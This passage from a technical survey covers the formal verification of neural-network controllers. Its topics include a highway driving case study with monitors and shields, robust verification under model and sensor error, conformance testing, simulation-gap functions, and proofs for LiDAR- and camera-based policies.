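Because of the first difference, braking could make the car speed up. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, the "brake" action lowered the target to 15 and the car accelerated towards it. The researchers changed this setting and trained a new network that controlled the acceleration directly. The other four differences remained. The car ahead followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations devised to study traffic congestion, so the network rarely encountered an emergency stop during training.

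The new network never crashed in 1,000 runs of the default simulator. But the researchers used the verifier's 14,917 counterexample regions to find 538 crashes in the same simulator, all of which braking would have prevented. They found 3,593 crashes when they made the car ahead perform an emergency stop.

These crashes came from starting states that the verifier had picked out, so they do not give a crash rate. To measure one, the researchers sampled 1,000 starting states that met the safety condition. They made the car ahead brake hard and gave the following car only its minimum braking force. The network crashed in 996 of the 1,000 runs, although a safe controller could have avoided a crash in all of them. The experiment changed two premises at once, so it does not show how much each contributed to the crashes.

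### Zero crashes with a monitor or a shield

Prebet and colleagues also tested two safeguards, both based on the condition that ModelPlex derives from the proof. A *monitor* checks each action that the network chooses and replaces it with braking if the condition fails. A *shield* first removes all the actions that fail the condition, and the network's favourite among the rest is carried out by the car. Prebet and colleagues give these results for 1,000 runs in each setting, where a higher reward means better driving:

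| | Default simulator | Car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 crashes, reward 17.63 | 996 crashes, reward 5.44 |
| With monitor | 0 crashes, reward 16.72 | 0 crashes, reward 16.47 |
| With shield | 0 crashes, reward 17.63 | 0 crashes, reward 16.47 |

Both safeguards prevented every crash, and in ordinary traffic the shield did not lower the average reward. An unsafe network can therefore be part of a safe system if a proved condition limits its actions.

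The safeguards also depend on the environment model. The shield normally acts only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers relaxed the check to test only whether the current state met the safety condition. They also adjusted the speed limits in that test, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The theorem does not cover an environment that breaks its premises, so the zero crashes are an experimental result and not a consequence of the proof. They still suggest that the safeguards can tolerate some error in the model.

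### A retrained network and crashes that were not real

The researchers then tried to train a network that would pass verification. They started 80 per cent of the training runs in states that met the safety condition. At each decision, other cars had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop. The new network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons instead of 256. The researchers also simplified the task by fixing braking at 5 metres per second squared. In 1,000 test runs with hard braking ahead, the new network never crashed.

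The retrained network still failed verification. After 1.9 hours the verifier had returned 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default simulator and 8,713 with hard braking. Tests can therefore miss thousands of failures even when they are designed around the right danger. The totals are higher than the first network's, but they do not show that retraining made the network worse, because the second check covered traffic with up to five cars instead of two.

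The simulator's step size caused some of the new crashes, which seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in the default simulator and 40 with hard braking, the car crashed even if it performed an emergency stop, which should keep it safe according to the proof. The simulator uses Euler's method, which treats the speed at the start of each time step as constant throughout the step, so a braking car travels too far. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 90 metres, but Euler's method with ten steps per second gives 91.5 metres. For a car ahead that brakes from 10 metres per second, the error is only 0.5 metres. The simulated gap is therefore a metre too short, which can turn a near miss into a collision.

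With 100 steps per second, the error falls to a tenth of that, and the researchers found that the spurious crashes disappeared. Almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. The step size therefore explains why braking seemed to fail, but not why the network made decisions that led to crashes.

### Whether the model or the simulator was wrong

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks, and that the problem goes beyond this one case. They treated the formal model as correct and attributed every difference to the simulator, but they acknowledge that this is not always justified in practice. They ask whether they should have built an entirely different formal model instead of changing the network's actions. They defend their choice by pointing to the written specification, but add that other projects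 may not have one.

Whether the simulator or the formal model is inaccurate probably depends on the mismatch. The simulator was wrong about the step-size crashes, because real cars do not move in jumps of a tenth of a second. It also wrongly left out emergency stops, which happen on highways. The braking action is less clear. Many real cars have software that turns a target speed into an acceleration, as the simulator did, and for those cars the formal model would be inaccurate. The specification shows which behaviour the organisers of the challenge intended. Finding out how a particular car behaves would require measuring it, and the study compared neither description with a real car.

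## Bounded error in the model of the dynamics

Models of cars and aircraft are never exact, but engineers can often put a limit on the error. For example, they may know a vehicle's mass to within 5 per cent, or the strongest wind in which it will operate. *Robust verification* replaces the single model with an *uncertainty set*, which is a bounded set of possible parameters, disturbances or transition probabilities. It then proves safety for every member of the set, so the proof covers the real system if that system is in the set, even when nobody knows which member it is.

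### Tolerances in the running example

Suppose nobody knows the exact gain g in the running example. The policy still outputs −x, so the next state is (1 − g)x + w. If the disturbance w never exceeds d in size, the region |x| ≤ 1.2 is invariant as long as

1.2 × |1 − g| + d ≤ 1.2.

With the nominal gain of 0.5, this gives the earlier disturbance limit of 0.6. If disturbances stay below 0.3, the condition becomes |1 − g| ≤ 0.75, so the gain may err by up to 0.25 in either direction. It could rise as far as 1.75, but a vehicle with a gain below 0.25 steers too weakly to recover from one gust before the next arrives. Gain errors and disturbances share the same margin, so every 0.1 by which the gain falls below 0.5 lowers the tolerable disturbance by 0.12.

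Since the condition concerns a single step, the guarantee holds even if the gain changes from one step to the next. For plants with several state variables, this is stronger than a proof for each constant gain, because a closed loop can be stable at every fixed parameter value but unstable when the parameter keeps switching between those values.

A simpler approach treats the gain error as extra disturbance. At the edge of the region, an error of 0.25 shifts the next state by 0.3, which brings the total disturbance to 0.6, and the invariant still holds. But this approach allows for an extra disturbance of 0.3 everywhere, which is too much near the middle of the lane, where the gain error has almost no effect. If there is no wind and the gain is between 0.25 and 0.75, the vehicle's distance from the middle shrinks by at least a quarter at every step. The simpler model shows only that the vehicle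 ends up within about 0.6 of the middle.

### Uncertainty in reachable sets and certificates

Reachability analysis handles an uncertainty set by enclosing the next states for all parameter values and then widening the result by the largest disturbance. With gains from 0.25 to 0.75 and disturbances up to 0.3, a set of radius r becomes one of radius 0.75r + 0.3. Starting from 1, the radius grows to 1.05, 1.09, 1.12, 1.14 and 1.15 over five steps, and it approaches 1.2 without reaching it.

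An uncertain parameter often multiplies another uncertain quantity, which linear bounds can't represent directly. Li and colleagues use a standard enclosure for products, the McCormick envelope. If s is at least a and x is at most h, then (h − x)(s − a) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xs ≤ ax + hs − ah.

In the running example, let s = 1 − g, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and let x lie between −1.2 and 1.2. The right-hand side is then at most 0.9, which is also the true maximum of xs. Adding the disturbance of 0.3 gives exactly 1.2, so this bound is enough to prove the invariant. However, each uncertain parameter becomes another input to the verifier, which adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split.

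In a barrier condition, the uncertainty appears as a margin. A disturbance of size d moves the next state by at most d, so it raises the barrier function B by at most d times B's steepest slope, ℓ. It is therefore enough to check that

B(nominal next state) ≤ −ℓd wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

The function B(x) = |x| − 1.2 has slope 1, so the undisturbed next state must be at least d inside the limit. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) develops robust conditions for systems that move in discrete steps.

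Li and colleagues give a similar condition for a Lyapunov function V. Suppose the value of V one step after state x is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + ν, where ν bounds the effect of the disturbance. From any state with V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν. The region V(x) ≤ ρ is therefore invariant if ν ≤ κρ.

### How far a system can drift from its model

Sometimes only a proof for the nominal model exists. It can still cover the real system for a while if it leaves some distance between the reachable states and the unsafe ones. Suppose that the real system's rate of change never differs from the model's by more than d. Suppose also that the closed loop has *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that at two states a distance z apart, the modelled rates of change differ by at most Lz. If the system and the model start from the same state, the distance between them grows at a rate of at most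 Lz + d. Solving this inequality gives a bound on the drift after time T:

z(T) ≤ (d/L)(exp(LT) − 1).

With d = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.017 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 5. If the nominal state provably stays at least 0.2 away from the unsafe set, the guarantee holds for the real system for about 3 seconds.

The bound is exact for some unstable systems, such as one whose state grows at a rate equal to its current value. For a policy that corrects errors, it is far too pessimistic, because L measures how strongly the closed loop reacts to a change of state but not whether the reaction shrinks or enlarges that change. In a continuous version of the running example, the state changes at a rate of −0.5x. With d = 0.01, the bound after 5 seconds is 0.22, but the true drift can never exceed 0.02.

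A neural policy can make the bound even larger, because L must account for the steepest part of the network. The faulty policy with the narrow spike has slopes of about 3,000, so L is about 1,500 and the bound exceeds 20 after 0.01 seconds. Robust reachability and robust certificates avoid this problem because they track what the policy does at each state.

### Setting the bounds from recorded runs

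A robust proof applies only if the true dynamics stay within its uncertainty set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relates this set to the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which engineers expect a system to work safely. Some bounds follow from physical limits. For example, a truck's weight must lie between its empty weight and its weight at maximum load. Such limits don't depend on a sample of measurements, but they cover only effects that somebody thought of.

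*Conformance testing* instead derives bounds from recorded runs. Suppose the vehicle in the running example moves from 1.00 to 0.62 in one step and to 0.25 in the next. The model predicts 0.50 and 0.31, so the disturbances were 0.12 and −0.06, and the bound on their size must be at least 0.12. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system can output, at every time step and in every test case. This condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties to the real system. A finite number of runs can show that a model is not conformant, but cannot prove that it is.

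The recorded runs can, however, support a statistical guarantee. Suppose n + 1 runs come independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, each is equally likely to contain the largest disturbance, so the last run exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) proves a general version. A linear program finds the uncertainty set that keeps the reachable sets as small as possible while still accounting for every recorded run. If the set has m adjustable bounds, a new run falls outside the model with an average probability of at most m/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five adjustable bounds, 500 runs make it nearly certain that the model covers at least 95 per cent of new runs, and covering 98 per cent with the same certainty takes about 1,160 runs.

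A model can have correct reachable sets and still fail to reproduce how the system behaves. For example, a model might predict that a pendulum pushed left or right from rest stays on that side for two measurements. If the real pendulum is on the right at the first measurement and on the left at the second, it is inside the reachable set both times, but the model could never produce this run. Correct reachable sets are enough for checking that the pendulum avoids certain positions, but if the property links several moments, such as returning to the middle within a second of leaving it, the model has to reproduce whole runs.

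In the experiments, the simulated pendulum was 5 per cent longer than its model and the simulated quadrotor 5 per cent heavier. Models fitted only to have the right reachable sets reproduced none of the unseen runs. Models fitted to reproduce whole runs, which is a stronger guarantee, matched 97 to 98 per cent of them with sets of nearly the same size. Models for an industrial robot, fitted to measured data, also reproduced about 98 per cent of unseen runs. But these runs were half-second extracts from the same 34 recordings that supplied the fitting data, so they provide little evidence that the models would reproduce new kinds of movement.

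The guarantee assumes that later runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Conformance testing therefore captures the variation present during recording, but the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when operating conditions change.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fitted an uncertainty set to six braking runs on a test bench, and it also enclosed two further runs. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller, and in the next run the brakes left the predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The researchers enlarged two of the six bounds, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. The new set enclosed the run because they had fitted it to that run, and a single run is thin evidence about the modified brakes. The original data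 were also sparse, since under the formula above, six random runs and six adjustable bounds guarantee an average coverage of only one in seven.

### Simulation-gap functions

Real runs are slow and expensive to collect, but a detailed simulator can start from any state as often as needed. A *simulation-gap function*, defined in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), bounds how far a simple model and a simulator can disagree after one step. If f is the model and f̂ the simulator, the function γ satisfies

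|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x and action u, with a separate bound for each state variable. The simulator then behaves like the simple model with a disturbance of at most γ, which robust methods can handle. Unlike a constant bound, γ can be small where the model is accurate.

The original version built γ from functions chosen in advance. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent γ with a neural network instead. They run the model and the simulator for one step from a dense set of sample states and actions, and train the network to stay above every measured gap. To cover the points between samples, they add a margin based on the Lipschitz constants of the gap and the network, which limit how quickly each can change.

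The method helped a wheeled robot that can also move sideways. In the Gazebo simulator, a controller designed for the simple model drove the robot into an obstacle, while one that took γ into account guided it to its target. The fitted gap was at most 0.11 metres per 0.3-second step. Based on the published constants, the allowance for unsampled points was about 0.20 metres, which makes up most of the bound. This allowance is large given that the robot can move only 0.3 metres along each axis in a step. Denser sampling would shrink it, but data collection and training already took a day and a half for two state variables, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables.

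The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the measured gap, which the researchers estimate from samples. If the simulator behaves differently in a very small region, such as when a wheel catches on an edge, the samples may miss it, which would make the estimate too low. Random testing of the policy with the narrow spike fails for the same reason.

Many simulators include random sensor and motor errors, so one run from each state isn't enough. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller designed with the original gap function 1,000 times from the same starting state, and the robot collided with obstacles in 44 runs. Their new method repeats each sample 1,000 times and bounds the gap between the model and the simulator's average. The resulting controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

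However, the theorem behind it covers only the average trajectory, with a probability of about 96 per cent. The average trajectory can be safe even when individual runs are unsafe. If gusts push the vehicle in the running example to 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, its average position is 0, which is safe, but every run is unsafe.

The size of the published bound is another reason for caution. It allows a position error of about 0.112 metres per 0.01-second step, although the robot can travel at most 0.01 metres in that time. In a second experiment, with a pendulum, the allowed velocity error is about eight times what the motor can correct in a step. No controller could withstand errors of this size if they always acted in the worst direction. The paper doesn't explain in detail how the controllers use the bound, so it is unclear how the guarantee follows. The absence of collisions is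 good evidence about this controller in this simulator, but it doesn't validate the bound.

Even a flawless simulation-gap function covers only the gap between the simple model and the simulator, not the gap between the simulator and reality. The simple model's error is at most the sum of the two. Both papers assume the simulator is close to reality and leave real-world measurements to future work. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with the highway simulator in which the "brake" action could speed up a car.

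### Uncertain transition probabilities

When the environment is random, the transition probabilities may be uncertain. A *Markov decision process* has a finite number of states and specifies the probability of each transition under each action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, these probabilities can take any value in an uncertainty set, often an interval for each transition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains how to extend the standard solution methods to this case.

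Suppose a vehicle is in the centre of its lane, at the edge, or off the road. At each step it moves from the centre to the edge with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. From the edge, it leaves the road with a probability between 0.02 and 0.1 and otherwise returns to the centre. *Value iteration* computes the probability of leaving the road within one step, then two, and so on, and the robust version uses the worst allowed probabilities at every stage. For a vehicle that starts in the centre, the worst-case probability of leaving the road within ten steps is about 14 per cent. With fixed probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, it would be about 4 per cent.

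This calculation works state by state because it assumes *rectangularity*, meaning that the uncertainty at one state is resolved independently of the uncertainty at the others (*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, 2026). If the same wind determines both probabilities, some combinations in the set may be impossible, and the result can be too pessimistic.

Certificates for random systems also differ in how much error they tolerate, and one that gives a better bound can need a much more accurate estimate of the fault rate. For the motor that sometimes reverses the command, the fifth power of |x|/1.2 gave a better bound than |x|/1.2 itself at an assumed reversal probability of 0.1. However, |x|/1.2 remains valid for reversal probabilities up to 0.5, whereas its fifth power fails above about 0.13.

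### The cost of wider coverage

A larger uncertainty set covers more possible systems, but it limits what any one policy can achieve. If the gain in the running example is exactly 0.5, the best policy is u = −2x, which cancels the state in one step and tolerates disturbances up to 1.2. With a gain of 2.2, the same policy would multiply the state by −3.4. No linear policy does better over the full range of gains from 0.5 to 2.2 than u = −0.74x, which keeps the vehicle safe only for disturbances up to about 0.44.

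*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measures how model error affects stability guarantees for a small neural controller that balances an inverted pendulum. The torque that reaches the pendulum may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent, and the error may change at every step. The paper computes the region of angles and angular velocities for which stability can be proved despite this error. It compares α,β-CROWN with an older method based on linear matrix inequalities, which replaces each nonlinear part of the system with quadratic bounds.

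| Method | Certified area (rad × rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and certificate | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, retrained certificate | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, retrained controller and certificate | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

All four proofs cover the same torque errors. The first two also share a controller and certificate, so the more than sevenfold difference between them comes entirely from the analysis. A certified region may therefore be small more because the method is loose than because the policy is fragile.

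In another experiment, the researchers replaced the 25 per cent torque error with a separate disturbance of up to a tenth of the maximum torque. α,β-CROWN then certified an area of 8.2 for the original controller and certificate. That proof includes the case with no disturbance, so the area for an exact model must be at least 8.2. Allowing for the torque error therefore reduced the certified area by at least 27 per cent. The proofs apply to a version of the pendulum that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the study didn't include a physical pendulum.

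Measurements during operation can reduce this drawback if the uncertainty is about a fixed quantity, such as a drone's payload. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) propose a controller that learns the effects of payload and wind in flight. It acts conservatively while its estimates are uncertain and less so as data arrive. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly. Learning can't remove uncertainty about the next gust of wind, so the controller still needs a margin for that.

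## Changes in what the policy observes

A wrong observation can cause a crash even when the model of the dynamics is exact, because the policy chooses an action that suits a different state. If the error is a bounded number added to a measurement, the methods of the previous section cover it. Cameras and laser scanners are harder because the proof needs a model of every observation the sensor might produce in each state.

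### A biased sensor

Suppose the position sensor in the running example always reads b too high. The policy receives x + b and outputs −(x + b), so the next state is

x − 0.5(x + b) = 0.5x − 0.5b.

A constant bias therefore acts as a disturbance of size 0.5|b|. The region |x| ≤ 1.2 is invariant for disturbances up to 0.6, so without wind it remains invariant for a bias of up to 1.2 in either direction. Wind adds to the disturbance, so gusts of up to 0.3 reduce the tolerable bias to 0.6.

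The vehicle now settles at −b instead of returning to the middle of the lane, because the sensor reads 0 there and the policy stops correcting. The policy u = −2x, which steers harder, withstands twice as much wind as u = −x, but it also reacts twice as strongly to the bias, so the largest bias it tolerates is still 1.2.

The proof also covers a sensor error that changes at every step, as long as its size never exceeds 1.2. The harm from a given error depends on the policy. For the faulty policy with the narrow spike, an error of 0.001 can change the action from about −0.9 to 2.1.

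### Why images and laser scans are harder

In general, the observation is h(x, ξ), where x is the state and ξ stands for everything else that affects the sensor, such as lighting and weather. The closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(h(x(k), ξ(k)))).

For the biased sensor, h is just x + b. For a camera, h would have to give the brightness of every pixel, and no equation describes all the images a real camera might record.

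Describing the images without reference to the state doesn't work well either. Verifiers of image classifiers often let each pixel differ slightly from a reference image. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel. If a white line on a dark road shifts sideways by its own width, some pixels go from black to white. A bound that allows every pixel to change that much admits every possible image, including random noise.

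Splitting the space of images into small regions is also infeasible. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied an aircraft that taxis using images of only 8 by 16 pixels in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Halving the range of each of the 128 pixels would give about 3 × 10³⁸ regions, whereas the aircraft's state has only two variables. Researchers therefore place a model of the sensor in front of the policy, as in the taxiing benchmark mentioned earlier, and verify the two together.

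### A racing car in two corridors

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of such proofs with real driving. Their car is one-tenth scale and carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. A network steers it round a right-angled bend between two corridors at up to about 2.4 metres per second. From any starting position in a range 20 centimetres wide, the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

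The sensor model is plain geometry. If a wall is a distance d away and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos α,

up to a maximum range of 5 metres. Rays that run almost parallel to a wall cause the verifier trouble. For a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the car by one degree can change the reading of a ray at 80 degrees from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. The same turn changes the reading of a ray that meets the wall head-on by about a tenth of a millimetre. Near the bend, a ray may also hit either of two walls depending on exactly where the car is, and the verifier has to follow every possible combination.

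Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 policies that used only 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan, and their tool, Verisig, verified ten of the policies. With 41 rays, it verified one policy on 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range and had not finished the other two after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it verified none. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, so most of the difficulty came from the car and its sensor.

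The researchers then tested all 12 policies on a car in a real corridor with the modelled dimensions. Each policy made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |
| The 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
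| The 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Worst verified policy | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Only the covers differed between the two settings, so reflections are the likely cause of the extra crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor detects no obstacle. The geometric formula never produces such a reading next to a wall, so the proofs did not apply to these runs. The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays at random near the bend. The verified policy that had crashed in all ten runs without covers was safe in only 24 per cent of the simulated runs.

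The results do not show that verified policies are safer than unverified ones. In the covered corridor, the two unverified policies did at least as well as the ten verified ones, although Ivanov and colleagues write that the verification result correlated strongly with safe behaviour there. These figures mainly show that the sensor model was fairly accurate without reflections. In the uncovered corridor, the verified policies did better on average, but one of the two unverified policies was safe in eight runs and the other in none. Ten runs per policy are also too few to estimate a crash rate, since nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 56 and 99.7 per cent.

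How hard a policy was to verify may be more informative. Seven policies passed with the starting range cut into 0.5-centimetre pieces, and they were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs. The other five needed smaller pieces or never passed, and they were safe in 20 of 50. The researchers think a policy that needs small pieces is likely to be sensitive to its inputs. But six of the seven were trained with one algorithm and all of the other five with another, so the training algorithm could explain the difference.

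### Adding the failed rays to the model

In 2020 the researchers could not train a policy that coped with missing rays. Waite, Robey and colleagues instead included the missing rays in the sensor model in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Using 115 of the recorded runs, they trained a classifier to predict which rays fail at each position and heading. The sensor model calculates an ideal scan, then sets the rays flagged by the classifier to the maximum range. Another small network estimates the missing readings before the scan reaches the policy. With these parts in the loop, Verisig proved that one of the 2020 policies gets safely round the bend from anywhere in the 20-centimetre range.

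Waite and colleagues judge the model by its effect on steering, because the model's scan can differ from the real one without changing the steering command, while a single wrong ray can change it greatly. The average steering error was small, but the largest was sometimes 30 degrees, which is the full steering range. They also compared how often four policies drove safely in simulation and in reality. For three policies, the two figures differed by at most 8 percentage points. However, for one of these three, the 2020 results list five safe runs out of ten rather than the nine used in the comparison. The fourth policy crashed in every real run but drove safely in 29 per cent of simulated runs.

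All the recordings went into training, so the study has no test on unseen data. The researchers also did not drive the real car with the added network. The classifier assigns a single pattern of failed rays to each position and heading, so the proof doesn't cover a ray that fails on one run and works on the next, or a metal cabinet put in the corridor after the recordings were made.

### Images assembled from known objects

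Some simulated scenes are simple enough to describe with equations. Estornell and colleagues treat an image as a background with movable parts, such as the cart and the pole in the cart-pole task. The state determines how far each part has shifted or turned. If a part covers a share α of a pixel, the pixel's brightness is

α × (brightness of the part) + (1 − α) × (brightness of the background).

Suppose a black pole in front of a white background covers between 20 and 60 per cent of a certain pixel, depending on the pole's angle. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, that pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.8. The method computes linear bounds for every pixel as functions of the angle, then passes them through the policy and the plant as in ordinary reachability analysis.

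Estornell and colleagues computed sound reachable sets over several steps for three standard simulated tasks, using colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images took 17 seconds for cart-pole and 26 seconds for a two-link pendulum. The sets became looser with each step, as they usually do.

The experiments measure how loose the sets are but do not compare the assembled images with those from a real camera. The researchers acknowledge that using the method outside a simulator would require further guarantees. The model leaves out shadows, glare and any object not on the list of parts, but its bounds follow exactly from stated equations, so an engineer can tell which effects it includes.

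### A generator for runway images

For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues learned the sensor model from 10,000 images made in a flight simulator. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. Their generator takes as input the aircraft's state and two *latent* numbers, which stand for whatever else varies between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained a simpler network to imitate the generator and connected its output to the policy's input.

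The aircraft provably stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, for every image the simplified generator can produce. For headings within 10 degrees of straight, the set of reachable states also shrinks within 16 seconds to a region near the centre and then stops changing, so that region is an invariant.

To measure fidelity, Katz and colleagues take each training image o, recorded in state s, and find the closest image that the generator G can produce in the same state:

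distance = minimum over z of ‖G(z, s) − o‖,

where z stands for the latent numbers. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. *Recall* is the share of training images within some chosen distance. The measure exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which seemed to produce only images taken between two dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would have left out most views of the dashes.

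However, recall on training images does not show how well the generator does on new ones, and two images that differ by only a few pixels can lead to different actions. The generator also often produced images with visible defects near the edge of the original latent range, from −1 to 1, so the researchers cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This decision looks reasonable and hardly changed recall, but it removed 36 per cent of the latent square from the proof.

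Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied the same taxiing task and found failures that a generator could easily miss. They rendered simulator images at about a million combinations of sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, and calculated from which states the aircraft would leave the runway. Their method checks only grid points, so it finds failures but does not prove safety.

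On one stretch in the morning, the aircraft steered towards a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and left the runway. When the researchers masked the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely on that stretch at night, when the marking was too dark to affect the network. Elsewhere, the centreline was also too dark at night, and the aircraft left the runway from a state that was safe in the morning.

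Katz and colleagues took their training images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. Nothing in that training would make the generator produce a runway at night or a marking absent from that stretch, so a proof based on the generator can miss failures caused by either.

### World models with one image or many

Latent numbers in a GAN have no physical meaning, so it is hard to know what range of them a proof should cover. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that verifiers therefore have to choose wide ranges, so the proof also covers images that the camera would never record. They replace the GAN with a *world model*, a network that learns to generate an environment's observations. Theirs has no latent numbers and produces one image per state.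 Training gives more weight to pixels that affect the policy's action and penalises differences between the policy's actions on real and generated images.

On four simulated tasks, the world model gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. It also matched the simulator's camera more closely. Some of the improvement probably comes from proving less. With one image per state, the proof doesn't account for changes in lighting, just as the first proof for the running example didn't account for wind. The world model's training also depends on the policy's actions, so a retrained policy may need a new world model.

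In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett reintroduced variation in a form that people can interpret, because their latent numbers can be physical quantities. The main experiment uses one, the altitude of the sun, and the proof covers every value from 0 to 90 degrees. The sun may jump to a new altitude at every step, so the proof allows for more variation than a real day would bring.

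In the experiment, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and another chooses how hard to brake. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. They also applied their verification procedure to an older GAN for greyscale images.

| Sensor model | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
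|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The researchers had analyzed only three of the undecided cells in the last row. The colour analysis had taken 550 hours of graphics-processor time, and they estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 hours in total.

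The unsafe cells are weak evidence against the policy. According to the benchmark's equations, the car can decelerate by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In roughly 32 per cent of the starting region, no controller could avoid the obstacle, and this accounts for most of the cells in which the verifier found a crash.

Akinwande and colleagues measure their world model's fidelity on simulated images not used in training. The typical pixel error was about 12 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 19 per cent for an older colour GAN with more than a hundred times as many parameters. On a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, the world model reached 0.82 and the GAN 0.49. These figures are averages. A guarantee for the camera would require every image it records to lead to an action that the proof has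 considered, and the researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. The training images come from one simulated town, and the sun's altitude does not represent rain, fog or a dirty lens.

The perception network's accuracy also conflicts with ease of verification. The colour result uses a simpler network than the original benchmark does. A network of the original type and size misjudged the distance by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler one. But in about ten hours of GPU time, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with the more accurate network, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

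### Learned shifts as specifications

A generator can also describe a shift directly, by turning a clear image into a foggy or blurred one. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used this idea for image classifiers. Their generator G takes an image and a latent vector z, and the property is that

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier gives the image G(image, z) its correct label.

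The generator learns from pairs of images with and without the shift, and a larger δ allows a stronger shift. For each type of shift, the researchers chose 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly and counted how many they could certify.

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, small colour photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog, small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
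| Shear (slanting), handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the meaning of δ depends on the generator and on the image. Nobody can convert δ = 0.2 for fog into a visibility in metres. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included the shear task as a benchmark.

Waite and colleagues applied a similar method to control. In their simulated task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from small images. They trained generators that change an image's contrast or blur by a specified amount, and proved that the car reaches its goal over a range of contrast changes and a range of blur changes. For every modelled image they tested, the error in the estimated position stayed below 5 per cent of the track. The images all came from a simulator,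 and the method worked over a narrower range when blur and contrast changed together.

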